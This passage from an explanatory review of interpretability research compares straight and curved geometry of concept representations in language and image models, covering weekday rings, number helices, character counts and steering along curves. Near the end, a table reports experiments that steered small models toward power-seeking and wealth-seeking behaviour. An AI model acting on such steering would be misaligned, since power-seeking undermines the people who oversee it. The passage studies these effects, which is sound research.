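None of these arguments implies that intermediate amounts of a concept lie on a straight line. Park, Jiang and Yang all study concepts with two values, and two points always lie on a line. Adding the gender vector changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in exact proportion to the amount added, but those odds measure how likely a female word is. An activation that makes the two words equally likely represents uncertainty about gender, not a monarch of intermediate gender. Garg and colleagues allow graded amounts, but they assume straight lines from the start, whereas in other theories circles and curves follow from the statistics of the training data.

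With softmax, a model that sometimes ranks "warm" above both "cold" and "hot" cannot place the output vector for "warm" on the straight line between the other two. If it did, the vector's dot product with any activation would lie between those for "cold" and "hot", so "warm" could never be more likely than both.

The activations can still move in a straight line. With output vectors of (−1, 0) for "cold", (0, 0.5) for "warm" and (1, 0) for "hot", the most likely word changes from "cold" to "warm" to "hot" as an activation moves straight from (−3, 2) to (3, 2). But a curved path could produce the same sequence.

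## Whether intermediate amounts lie on a straight line

To test straightness, researchers collect activations for several amounts of a concept and check whether the middle ones lie on the line between the two ends. They commonly compute a centroid for each amount and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the centroids. If the centroids all lie on one line, the first component accounts for all of their variance. A linear probe can't show whether they do, as the quarter circle example demonstrated.

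For example, suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one. On the direction from the centre to Monday, Monday's projection is 1, Tuesday's and Sunday's are 0.62, Wednesday's and Saturday's are −0.22, and Thursday's and Friday's are −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days, and the same threshold works for every other day along its own direction, so linear probes can identify all seven days perfectly. But no single direction puts the days in weekly order, because projections rise around one half of the circle and fall around the other.

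### Rings of weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found rings like this in language models. The paper first defines when a feature needs more than one dimension, since two numbers may just be two separate features. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or never active together, like separate directions for different dog breeds. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

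A continuous ring is irreducible because, however we rotate it, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values. A straight line with independent noise around it is reducible because it can be separated into the amount and the noise. A quarter circle is irreducible even though it has a clear beginning and end, so the definition also covers graded concepts that follow a curved path.

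Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how nearly a feature can be split. They grouped similar vectors from sparse autoencoders and scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2. The group for weekdays ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. When the researchers combined the two scores differently, months fell to 105th. They could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, so it is unclear how common irreducible features are.

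To test whether models use the rings, the researchers asked 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day or month to another position on the ring and set everything outside the ring's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the rings but got only 8 day questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as it would have got by guessing.

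A ring can affect the answer even if the model does the calculation elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has a ring of months but works out "six months after August" with the same mechanism it uses for other additions. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The ring could still affect the answer if the model reads a month's number from it, because moving the activation would then change one of the numbers the model adds.

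In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. This suggests a continuous scale, but steering experiments suggest that the weekday ring is seven separate states. Weekdays aren't amounts, so their ring can't refute the claim that amounts lie on a line. Counts, years and ages are a more direct test of that claim.

### Numbers on a line and several circles

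Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the first principal component rises roughly in proportion to the number, so the activations do contain something close to a line from less to more. They also contain strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

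$$h(a) = c\,a + \sum_{T \in \{2,\,5,\,10,\,100\}} \left( p_T \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} + q_T \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \right),$$

where c, p and q are vectors fitted to the activations. The first term is a straight line, and each pair in the sum goes once around a circle every T numbers (for T = 2 it just alternates between even and odd). One line and one circle make an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full combination a generalised helix.

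Intermediate numbers are then far from the straight line between the ends. From 30 to 40, the activation goes once around the circle with period 10 and returns to its starting point on that circle. At the midpoint of the straight line, the linear part matches 35, but the position on the circle still matches a last digit of 0. The activation for 35 is on the opposite side of the circle.

To test which parts matter, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for a wrong number with a fitted activation for the right one and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. The table gives each fit's largest effect at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest effect of inserting the whole correct activation. The polynomial uses powers of a from 1 to 9 instead of circles, and the PCA column uses the first nine principal components.

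| Task | Line and circles | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, leaving out the line reduces the effect only from 86 to 82 percent, so most of what the model uses is in the circles. For division and multiplication, nine principal components do better than the line and circles, so the formula probably misses some of the structure. The first principal component also jumps sharply at 100, so even the nearly straight part doesn't continue the same way through larger numbers.

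### Character counts on a rippled curve

The most thorough study of a graded quantity is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to cover 95 percent of their variance. Yet a linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a linear probe can be very accurate even when the amounts don't lie on a straight line.

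The model uses this curve. Replacing its six-dimensional part with the average for another count changed where the model put the line break. Removing this part greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break, but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve works better than a line partly because the model has to tell neighbouring counts apart despite noise. Fitting 150 counts on a line requires either a very long line or steps too small to detect. A very long line doesn't help much, because the model rescales activations to a similar length before using them, which turns a straight line into an arc of at most half a circle.

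For example, suppose all 150 activations have length one. If they are evenly spaced along half a circle, neighbours are 0.021 apart. Suppose instead that six dimensions hold three circles of equal size, and the activation makes half a turn on the first, two turns on the second and five turns on the third as the count goes from 1 to 150. Neighbours are then 0.13 apart, more than six times as far, although the activations still have length one. The five-turn circle separates neighbours, and the slower circles distinguish counts that are one full turn apart on it.

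The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily as two counts get further apart. In Claude, their cosine similarity falls below zero, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels the others. The simulation contains no language, so crowding many ordered values into a few dimensions is enough to cause ripples.

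The other reason is that curves make some comparisons easy. If the count and the line width were single numbers, a dot product would just multiply them, and the result would keep growing as the count rose, without marking the point where it reaches the width. On a circle, the dot product is largest when the two positions match. Claude's attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens) rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Their response therefore peaks just before the line is full.

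How much a path needs to curve depends on the range of amounts it covers, so a short range may be close to straight even when the full range is not. Late in the network, Claude compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word, and the paths for both quantities are only moderately curved for values from 1 to 15.

The curve is also less regular than a true helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared another model's representation of character counts with an idealised helix and found a poor fit over the full range of 20 to 300 characters (R² = 0.18). Training with the helix as a target gave an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 7.9 for direct regression on the count and 4.6 for ordinary training on the task.

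### Distance along the curve

If amounts lie on a curve, the straight-line distance between two activations may be a poor measure of how different the amounts are. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out when distance along the curve is meaningful. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of years between two dates. Each value has a vector of length one, and the vectors form a representation manifold, which is a curve for an ordered quantity.

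They make two assumptions. Values and vectors correspond one to one, and small changes in the value cause small changes in the vector. For values that are close together, cosine similarity also depends only on the distance d between them, through a smooth function g:

$$\text{cosine similarity} = g(d^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0 .$$

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small d, the cosine similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) × d apart. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

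$$\text{length along the curve} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{distance between the values} .$$

In the earlier example with five amounts on a quarter circle, neighbouring amounts are 22.5 degrees apart, which makes the constant 0.39. The distance along the curve from amount 0 to amount 4 is four times this constant, or 1.57. The straight-line distance is 1.41, only 3.6 times the straight-line distance between neighbours. The theorem requires cosine similarity to track distance only for close values, so it still holds if similarity rises and falls between values further apart.

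Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, using activations that Engels and colleagues had extracted. The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. The researchers then measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, and distances along the curve matched this scale with a correlation of 0.99. They chose the scale after finding that the years weren't evenly spaced, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

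Their measurements alone can't test straightness, because they rescaled every activation to length one, which puts all the points on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so some bending was inevitable. But rescaling alone doesn't explain the curve for the years, because it would turn a straight line into an arc in a single plane, and this curve also bends through a third dimension.

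Modell and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that networks bend their representations because extra bends let later layers compute more with a single weighted sum, much as a probe could pick out the middle amount on the quarter circle. For example, if one coordinate of the path follows the square of the year, a weighted sum can peak in the 1950s.

### Curves from word statistics

Bends may also come directly from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the shapes for word vectors, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of two of them approximates how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict.

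In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so January and February are about as closely associated as June and July. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves a table of these associations almost unchanged. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of such a table are waves. For months, the two largest are a sine and a cosine that repeat once a year, and together they place the months on a circle.

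Years don't repeat, so the result is an open curve. The shape depends on how quickly the association between two years fades as they get further apart. If it fades slowly compared with the whole range, the formulas reduce to sin(πx/2), cos(πx)/2, sin(3πx/2)/3 and so on, where x runs from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last. The table shows five positions.

| Position x | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
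|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

The first component always rises, and a linear regression on it alone predicts the year with an R² of 0.986, but this component accounts for only 61 percent of the variance. The middle year is at (0, 0.5, 0), while the midpoint between the two ends is at (0, −0.5, 0), so the path is bent. Gurnee and colleagues found the same combination of an accurate probe and a bent path for character counts. The example also explains how dates can be as easy to read with linear probes as Gurnee and Tegmark found.

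The predicted shapes closely matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. The ring of months remained when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because the months' associations with many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to put them in order. The proofs cover only word vectors, though, and language models also use context. For example, the ring in a language model became rounder in later layers when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

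### Rings made of one-dimensional features

If text statistics can produce a ring, the ring may not be a concept in its own right. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using a network whose features they knew. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage, and trained a network to compress that list into far fewer numbers and recover it. Every word had its own direction, and the compressed activation was the sum of the directions for the words present, so the linear representation hypothesis was true by construction.

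The directions for the twelve months still formed a ring in calendar order, but each month was a one-dimensional feature, since a linear decoder could recover which months were present with an R² of 0.98. The ring saves space because words that often occur together can help to recover each other. The direction for "December" partly points towards the one for "Christmas", for example, which makes "Christmas" easier to recover in passages that contain both.

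The months formed a ring only when the network had to compress them into a small number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the directions for the months became perpendicular and the ring disappeared, while Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement up to a higher number of dimensions. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, and one with twelve dimensions gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others.

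A ring of months doesn't prove that the linear representation hypothesis is false, because the same activations can also be described as twelve directions, one for each month. Engels and colleagues would still count the ring as irreducible, because their definition allows only rotations that split a feature into perpendicular parts, and twelve directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular.

The reply treats January to December as twelve separate concepts, each present or absent, with no direction for "later in the year", so it doesn't defend the claim that amounts lie on a straight line. If the same reasoning explained a curve of ages, the hypothesis would hold for individual ages but not for age as a quantity. The network would have directions for "twenty", "forty" and "sixty", but moving further along any of them would not mean greater age.

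Rings can also form without compression. The word vectors of Karkada and colleagues form rings even with as many dimensions as the statistics require, because they are trained to reproduce the associations between words. The network of Prieto and colleagues is trained only to recover which words are present, so nothing in its training favors keeping the ring when there are enough dimensions for perpendicular directions. A language model's training may involve both goals to some extent.

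Prieto and colleagues also describe curves that don't come from correlations. A network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) arranges numbers in circles because the calculation requires their sines and cosines, even though no two numbers occur together more often than others. Accuracy fell from 100 to 94 percent when the researchers kept only the sines and cosines in the activations, and to 3 percent when they removed only those. A linear probe can separately read the sines and cosines that make up the circle, but the numbers themselves don't lie on a line.

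### How strong the case for curves is

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes the strongest position. It cites dozens of papers and calls the evidence for curved geometry in networks "abundant and undeniable". This is mostly justified as a claim about where activations lie. Character counts, numbers and years all have an obvious order, and their activations lie on curves. Researchers have reported similar curves for age and temperature.

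But many of the examples are rings of weekdays, months or hues, which don't run from less to more. Goodfire uses "linear" for the view that a concept is a direction and its intensity is the distance along it. By that definition the months of Prieto and colleagues are linear, although Goodfire cites their work as evidence for loops. A long list of curves also can't establish how common curves are, just as a long list of directions can't establish the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) takes a middle position, describing activations as sums of points from many nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are straight.

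Other tests of ordered concepts have had mixed results. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked in three smaller models for curves like Claude's, using four kinds of quantity: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. Clear one-dimensional curves appeared only when the model could work out the amount from the token itself. Otherwise the activations had more dimensions or no coherent shape, so the lack of a clear curve didn't imply a straight line.

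The best evidence for lines comes from *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), which examined a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adjectives of size, from those meaning small to "enormous" and "gigantic", were the most clearly ordered along an approximately straight path. Digits came next, and months didn't fit a line. However, the main measures were the R² of a probe and the correlation between rank and a principal component. Both can be nearly perfect even when the points lie on a curve, as the example with years showed, so the result is stronger evidence of order than of straightness.

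A model can also use a straight part of a curve by itself. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers was larger. The numbers lay on a curve, but changing the activation along a single direction was enough to change which number the model chose. The researchers don't claim that the model needs this direction, since it may have other ways to reach the answer. They also tested only one kind of comparison.

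Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, examined the rest of the curve in a small model trained to report the largest number so far in a sequence. The first principal component accounted for 70 percent of the variance and rose almost steadily with the number. When they replaced only this component with that of a larger number, the model treated the original number as larger in 40 percent of the relevant cases, but reported the replacement number in under 1 percent. When they replaced everything except this component, the model reported the replacement number in 92 percent of cases, and its comparisons changed in under 3 percent. A linear probe predicted the number with an R² of 0.981, but its weights were at an angle of 78 degrees to the component the model used for comparing.

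## What a model does when its activations are moved along the line

A concept direction is most useful if adding more of it makes the model's output show more of the concept. In the birth-year experiments described earlier, larger steps along a vector usually made the model give later years. But this trend is a weak test when activations lie on a curve, because a straight step from one end towards the other passes through points that no input produces. The outputs there may be wrong even if the overall trend is right. Several studies from 2026 moved activations along a straight line and along a fitted curve, then compared the outputs.

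### A fixed vector and a step along a curve

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the two ways of moving an activation x as

$$\text{fixed vector: } x' = x + \alpha v, \qquad \text{curve: } x' = x + \gamma\big(e(x)+\alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(x)\big).$$

In both rules, α sets the size of the step. The point at position z along the curve is γ(z), and the function e estimates an activation's position on the curve. The curve rule starts from that estimate, moves α further along the curve, and adds the difference between the new point and the old one to the activation. Anything else the activation represents, such as the background of a picture, stays the same.

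If the curve is a straight line, then γ(z) = c + zw for some vectors c and w. The difference is then

$$\big[c + (z+\alpha)w\big] - \big[c + zw\big] = \alpha w ,$$

so the curve rule becomes the fixed-vector rule with v = w. On any other curve, the vector to add depends on where the activation starts.

In the earlier example with five amounts on a quarter circle, the step from the lowest amount to the next is (−0.08, 0.38), and the step from the fourth to the fifth is (−0.38, 0.08). Both steps are 0.39 long, but their directions differ by 67.5 degrees, so no single vector can match both. The vector from the lowest amount to the highest is about 34 degrees away from each.

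Some experiments replace the activation with a point on a path instead of adding a vector to it. If h₀ and h₁ are the activations at the two ends, u₀ and u₁ are their positions on the curve, and t runs from 0 to 1, the paths are

$$\text{straight: } (1-t)h_0 + t h_1, \qquad \text{curved: } \gamma\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big).$$

These also coincide when the curve is a straight line.

### Five levels of curliness and age

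Image generators suit this kind of test because a researcher can ask in words for an intermediate level of a concept and look at the resulting image. Earlier work on them gave some support to the idea that concepts are straight lines. According to Butt and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues found in 2023 that activations at the narrowest layer of one type of generator were largely linear, and that scaling a single vector there gradually changed features of the picture. Later researchers found their vectors in other ways but still added a multiple of a fixed vector.

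Butt and colleagues tested FLUX.1, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a text prompt. For each concept, they chose five ordered levels. The levels for hair were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily; those for a man's age were preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged and elderly. They generated all five pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in the words for the level. They recorded what one block of layers added to the activations for each of the picture's 4,096 patches. They chose this block because removing its contribution made the pictures lose the requested curls or expression.

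For each intermediate level, the average displacement from the first level was compared with the line from the first level to the last. The measure was a residual that is 0 if the displacement lies on the line and 1 if it is at right angles to it. The residual was above 0.4 at every intermediate level of every concept, and typically above 0.7.

They conclude that at most 30 percent of the displacement lies along the line. That is a mistake if the residual is a ratio of lengths, as their name for it ("residual norm") suggests. By Pythagoras' theorem, a displacement with 0.7 of its length at right angles to the line has √(1 − 0.7²) of its length, or 71 percent, along it. The 30 percent figure would be right only if the residual were a ratio of squared lengths, and then only as a share of the squared length.

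The deviation is large even after this correction. The table gives the residual, as a ratio of lengths, for five evenly spaced points on some simple shapes.

| Shape | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter circle | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Half circle | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Five points, all equally far from each other | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Typical values above 0.7 imply at least as much deviation as in a half circle. But large residuals don't require a smooth curve. Five unrelated words would give exactly the values in the last row if their activations were equally long and all at right angles to each other. The evidence for a curve comes from plots of the first principal components, where the levels form bent paths, and from the results of steering along the curve.

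Curliness, beard length and age are the study's better tests of whether a concept is a line from less to more, because each varies in amount. The stages from caterpillar to butterfly and the seasons from spring to deep winter are not fair tests, because they are not amounts of one thing and a straight path would be surprising.

### Pictures along the line and along the curve

To fit the curve, Butt and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a type of network built from learned functions of one variable. One part of it reduces an activation to a single position z. The other part has a separate function of z for each of the activation's 3,072 numbers, and together these functions trace out the curve. If x₁ to x₅ are the activations of one patch at the five levels and z₁ to z₅ are their positions, training minimises

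$$\sum_{i<j} \big\|\gamma(z_j)-\gamma(z_i)-(x_j-x_i)\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i<j}\max(0,\, z_i - z_j).$$

The first sum makes steps along the curve match the real differences between levels. The second, weighted by λ, penalises positions in the wrong order.

On new pictures, the curve's predicted average displacements had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the real ones, compared with 0.37 for a fixed direction. For hair curliness, the similarity was 0.88 for the curve and 0.20 for the fixed direction.

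The generated pictures differed in the same way. As the researchers increased the strength of a fixed vector, hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled, and a young face suddenly became elderly. When they followed the curve instead, the hair became wavy before it became curly, and the face passed through middle age. The next table gives averages over the concepts. The text match is the cosine similarity between the change in the picture and the change in the prompt, measured with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. FID measures how much the steered pictures as a group differ from pictures generated directly from prompts, so lower is better.

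| Version of FLUX.1 | Text match, fixed vector | Text match, curve | FID, fixed vector | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| Dev, 50 steps | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| Schnell, fitted to levels 1–3 only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

The researchers fitted the curve only to activations from the one-step version, but it also helped in the other two. The curve therefore probably doesn't just fit peculiarities of one setting.

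The advantage may not come entirely from the shape of the path. The curve also did better at the last level, even though a straight line drawn between the first and last levels is exact at both ends and bending should matter most in the middle. For coily hair in the one-step version, the text match was 0.283 with the curve and 0.139 with the fixed vector, possibly because the fixed vector is the same for every patch, whether it shows hair or background, while the step along the curve depends on the patch's activation. A fairer comparison would let the straight step vary between patches too.

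In the last row of the table, the learned curve was fitted only to straight through wavy hair, but it also succeeded with curly and coily hair. Beyond the levels used for fitting, its formula reduces to one function of z multiplied by a fixed vector, which is a straight line. The result therefore shows that fitting the curve gave a better direction for continuing, not that the path keeps bending there.

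### A large residual and a small non-linear share

Butt and colleagues also report how much the learned curves bend. Their measure, the non-linear share, is the fraction of a curve's variance that remains after subtracting the best straight-line fit. Over the full range of levels, this share was only 25 percent for hair curliness and 14 percent for facial expression, which seems hard to reconcile with residuals above 0.7.

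The residual compares each intermediate level with a line that starts at the first level and points towards the last. The non-linear share instead compares the curve with the straight line that fits it best, which can cut through the middle of the bend. It also uses squared distances, so the distance between the two ends counts far more than the bend. A half circle, for example, has a residual of 0.71 at its middle but a non-linear share of only 17 percent.

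The share also includes only the bending that the learned curve captured. In the one-step version, the curve left 47 percent of the variation in displacements unexplained, compared with 62 percent for the best straight line. Some of the remaining variation presumably comes from differences between pictures, since curling one person's hair doesn't change the same patches as curling another's.

The non-linear share grew steadily with the length of the curve segment, so small edits are nearly straight even for concepts with strongly bent paths. This may partly explain why the earlier work on image generators found gradual, near-linear editing. That work also studied a different type of network at a different layer, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

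### Why outputs jump

If the straight path cuts across a strongly bent curve, we would expect hair to stay straight and then suddenly curl. In the earlier example with seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle, suppose the later layers respond to whichever day is nearest in angle. Tuesday or Wednesday is nearest for two thirds of the path along the circle from Monday to Thursday, but for only 29 percent of the straight line. On that part of the line, the activation is also at most 0.36 from the centre, while every weekday is at distance one. If such a small signal is too small for the later layers to use, Tuesday and Wednesday may never appear in the output.

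In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found jumps like this in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. They averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 across all questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line.

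Along the curve, the model's probability moved steadily through neighbouring answers, such as from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, words that weren't possible answers together had more probability than any single answer.

To measure this, the researchers also drew a curve through the model's normal output distributions and added up the steered outputs' distances from it over the 50 steps. The table shows these totals. It also shows how well the distance between activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line, correlates with distance along the output curve.

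| Answers | Departure from normal outputs, curve | Departure, straight | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations are the weakest result, though they look the most impressive. If two curves pass through the same ages in the same order at fairly even steps, the distance between two ages along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of years between them. The two sets of distances will then correlate almost perfectly, whatever the shapes of the curves. For instance, distances along the quarter circle correlate perfectly with distances between five evenly spaced points on a straight line. The low figure of 0.36 is more informative, because it shows that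 the straight distance between two activations is a poor guide to how many years apart the ages are. A curve that bends back on itself, like the one for character counts, would have this effect.

The departures from normal outputs are better evidence, although the two paths weren't tested in quite the same way. Wurgaft and colleagues followed the curve by changing only the 64 principal components in which they had fitted it, leaving the rest of the activation as the question had produced it. They followed the straight line by replacing the whole activation with a mixture of two averages. This also erases information specific to the question, and that loss, rather than the straightness of the path, may have caused some of the odd outputs.

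A test in the opposite direction avoids part of this problem. The researchers chose a path of normal output distributions and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. For weekdays, months and letters, the resulting paths were close to the fitted curve, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, R² was only 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. So a natural change in outputs requires a bent path, but the fitted curve is only a rough guide to that path for age, the one concept of the four that is clearly an amount.

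The same jumps occur in a small network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues moved its activations between those for two positions of the car and had the network generate the resulting images. The car moved smoothly uphill along the curve, but along the straight line it was blurred or its position was unclear until it jumped to the end. These images are more convincing than the correlation of 0.99 reported for this network, because the researchers computed the network's "output" distribution over positions from distances between the activations.

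### A mean that moves and a spread that should not

Moving activations in a straight line can also change something the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-1B continues lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution, so its activations must contain estimates of both the mean and the standard deviation. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay on a smooth curve.

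Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the estimated mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The mean of the output reached 500, but the spread became much wider than 100. When they followed the fitted curve instead, the spread stayed close to its original value.

This failure is harder to explain than it looks. The researchers made the change at the last layer, where the model only has to rescale the activation and apply one matrix to get the logits. Without the rescaling, the halfway activation would produce the average of the two sets of logits. For two exact normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100, that average is

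$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-300)^2}{2\cdot 100^2}+\frac{(x-700)^2}{2\cdot 100^2}\right] = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} - 2 ,$$

which, apart from the constant, describes a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The straight step should then have worked perfectly. So the widening must come from the rescaling, or from ways in which the model's distributions aren't exactly normal, such as too much probability far from the mean. A bent path alone doesn't show that a straight step will fail. That also depends on what the remaining layers do with the points in between.

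Sarfati and colleagues had less success steering with probes. Linear probes told apart activations for nine means between 300 and 700, with accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But adding the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 also gave outputs that weren't close to the intended distributions. Combining all nine probe vectors, with weights that changed along the way, kept the spread close to 100, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

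### Curvature as a predictor of failure

If bent paths cause steering to fail, a measure of how bent they are should predict when it fails. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this first on artificial data, trying to move points from one group to another on a high-dimensional sphere whose radius was 10 divided by a chosen curvature. When the curvature was below 2, straight and curved steering worked about equally well. Above about 8, straight steering took the points far from the sphere, while curved steering remained stable.

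In this design, higher curvature means a smaller sphere, but the range of step sizes stays the same. A step that is short compared with a large sphere overshoots a small one, so the result depends on both the curvature and the step's length relative to the sphere's size. This fits the FLUX.1 finding that short stretches are nearly straight.

The curved method gives the activation extra coordinates, which are products of two or three of its numbers. An earlier example used the product a₁a₂ in a similar way to make the four corners of a square separable. The method adds a fixed vector in this larger space and then converts the result back into an ordinary activation. Because the conversion isn't linear, the direction and length of the step depend on the starting point.

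Raval and colleagues compared the methods on two small language models. The first four rows of the table show the largest increases, in percentage points, in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matched the behaviour. For the other rows, another model scored free-form answers for the trait on a scale of 0 to 100, and the table shows the increases in that score. A "corrigible" model is willing to let people correct or change it.

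| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-aware | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
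| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The table doesn't support the researchers' claim that curved steering "consistently outperforms" straight steering. In Llama, the straight vector was better for corrigibility and three of the four traits, and much better for rudeness. In Phi, the curved method won on all four behaviours and two of the traits, lost on humour and tied on excitement. On corrigibility, the curved method won by 91 points in Phi but lost slightly in Llama, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model as well as the concept.

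The link to curvature is also much weaker in these models than in the artificial data. Raval and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct the activations, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points by their straight-line distance. They read ratios other than 1 as evidence against a straight geometry. But they define the path's length using the reconstructed activations and the straight-line distance using the compressed ones, so a network that doubled every distance when reconstructing would give a ratio of 2 even for flat data. They also calculated the ratio for only four concepts, which is too few to test whether it predicts success.

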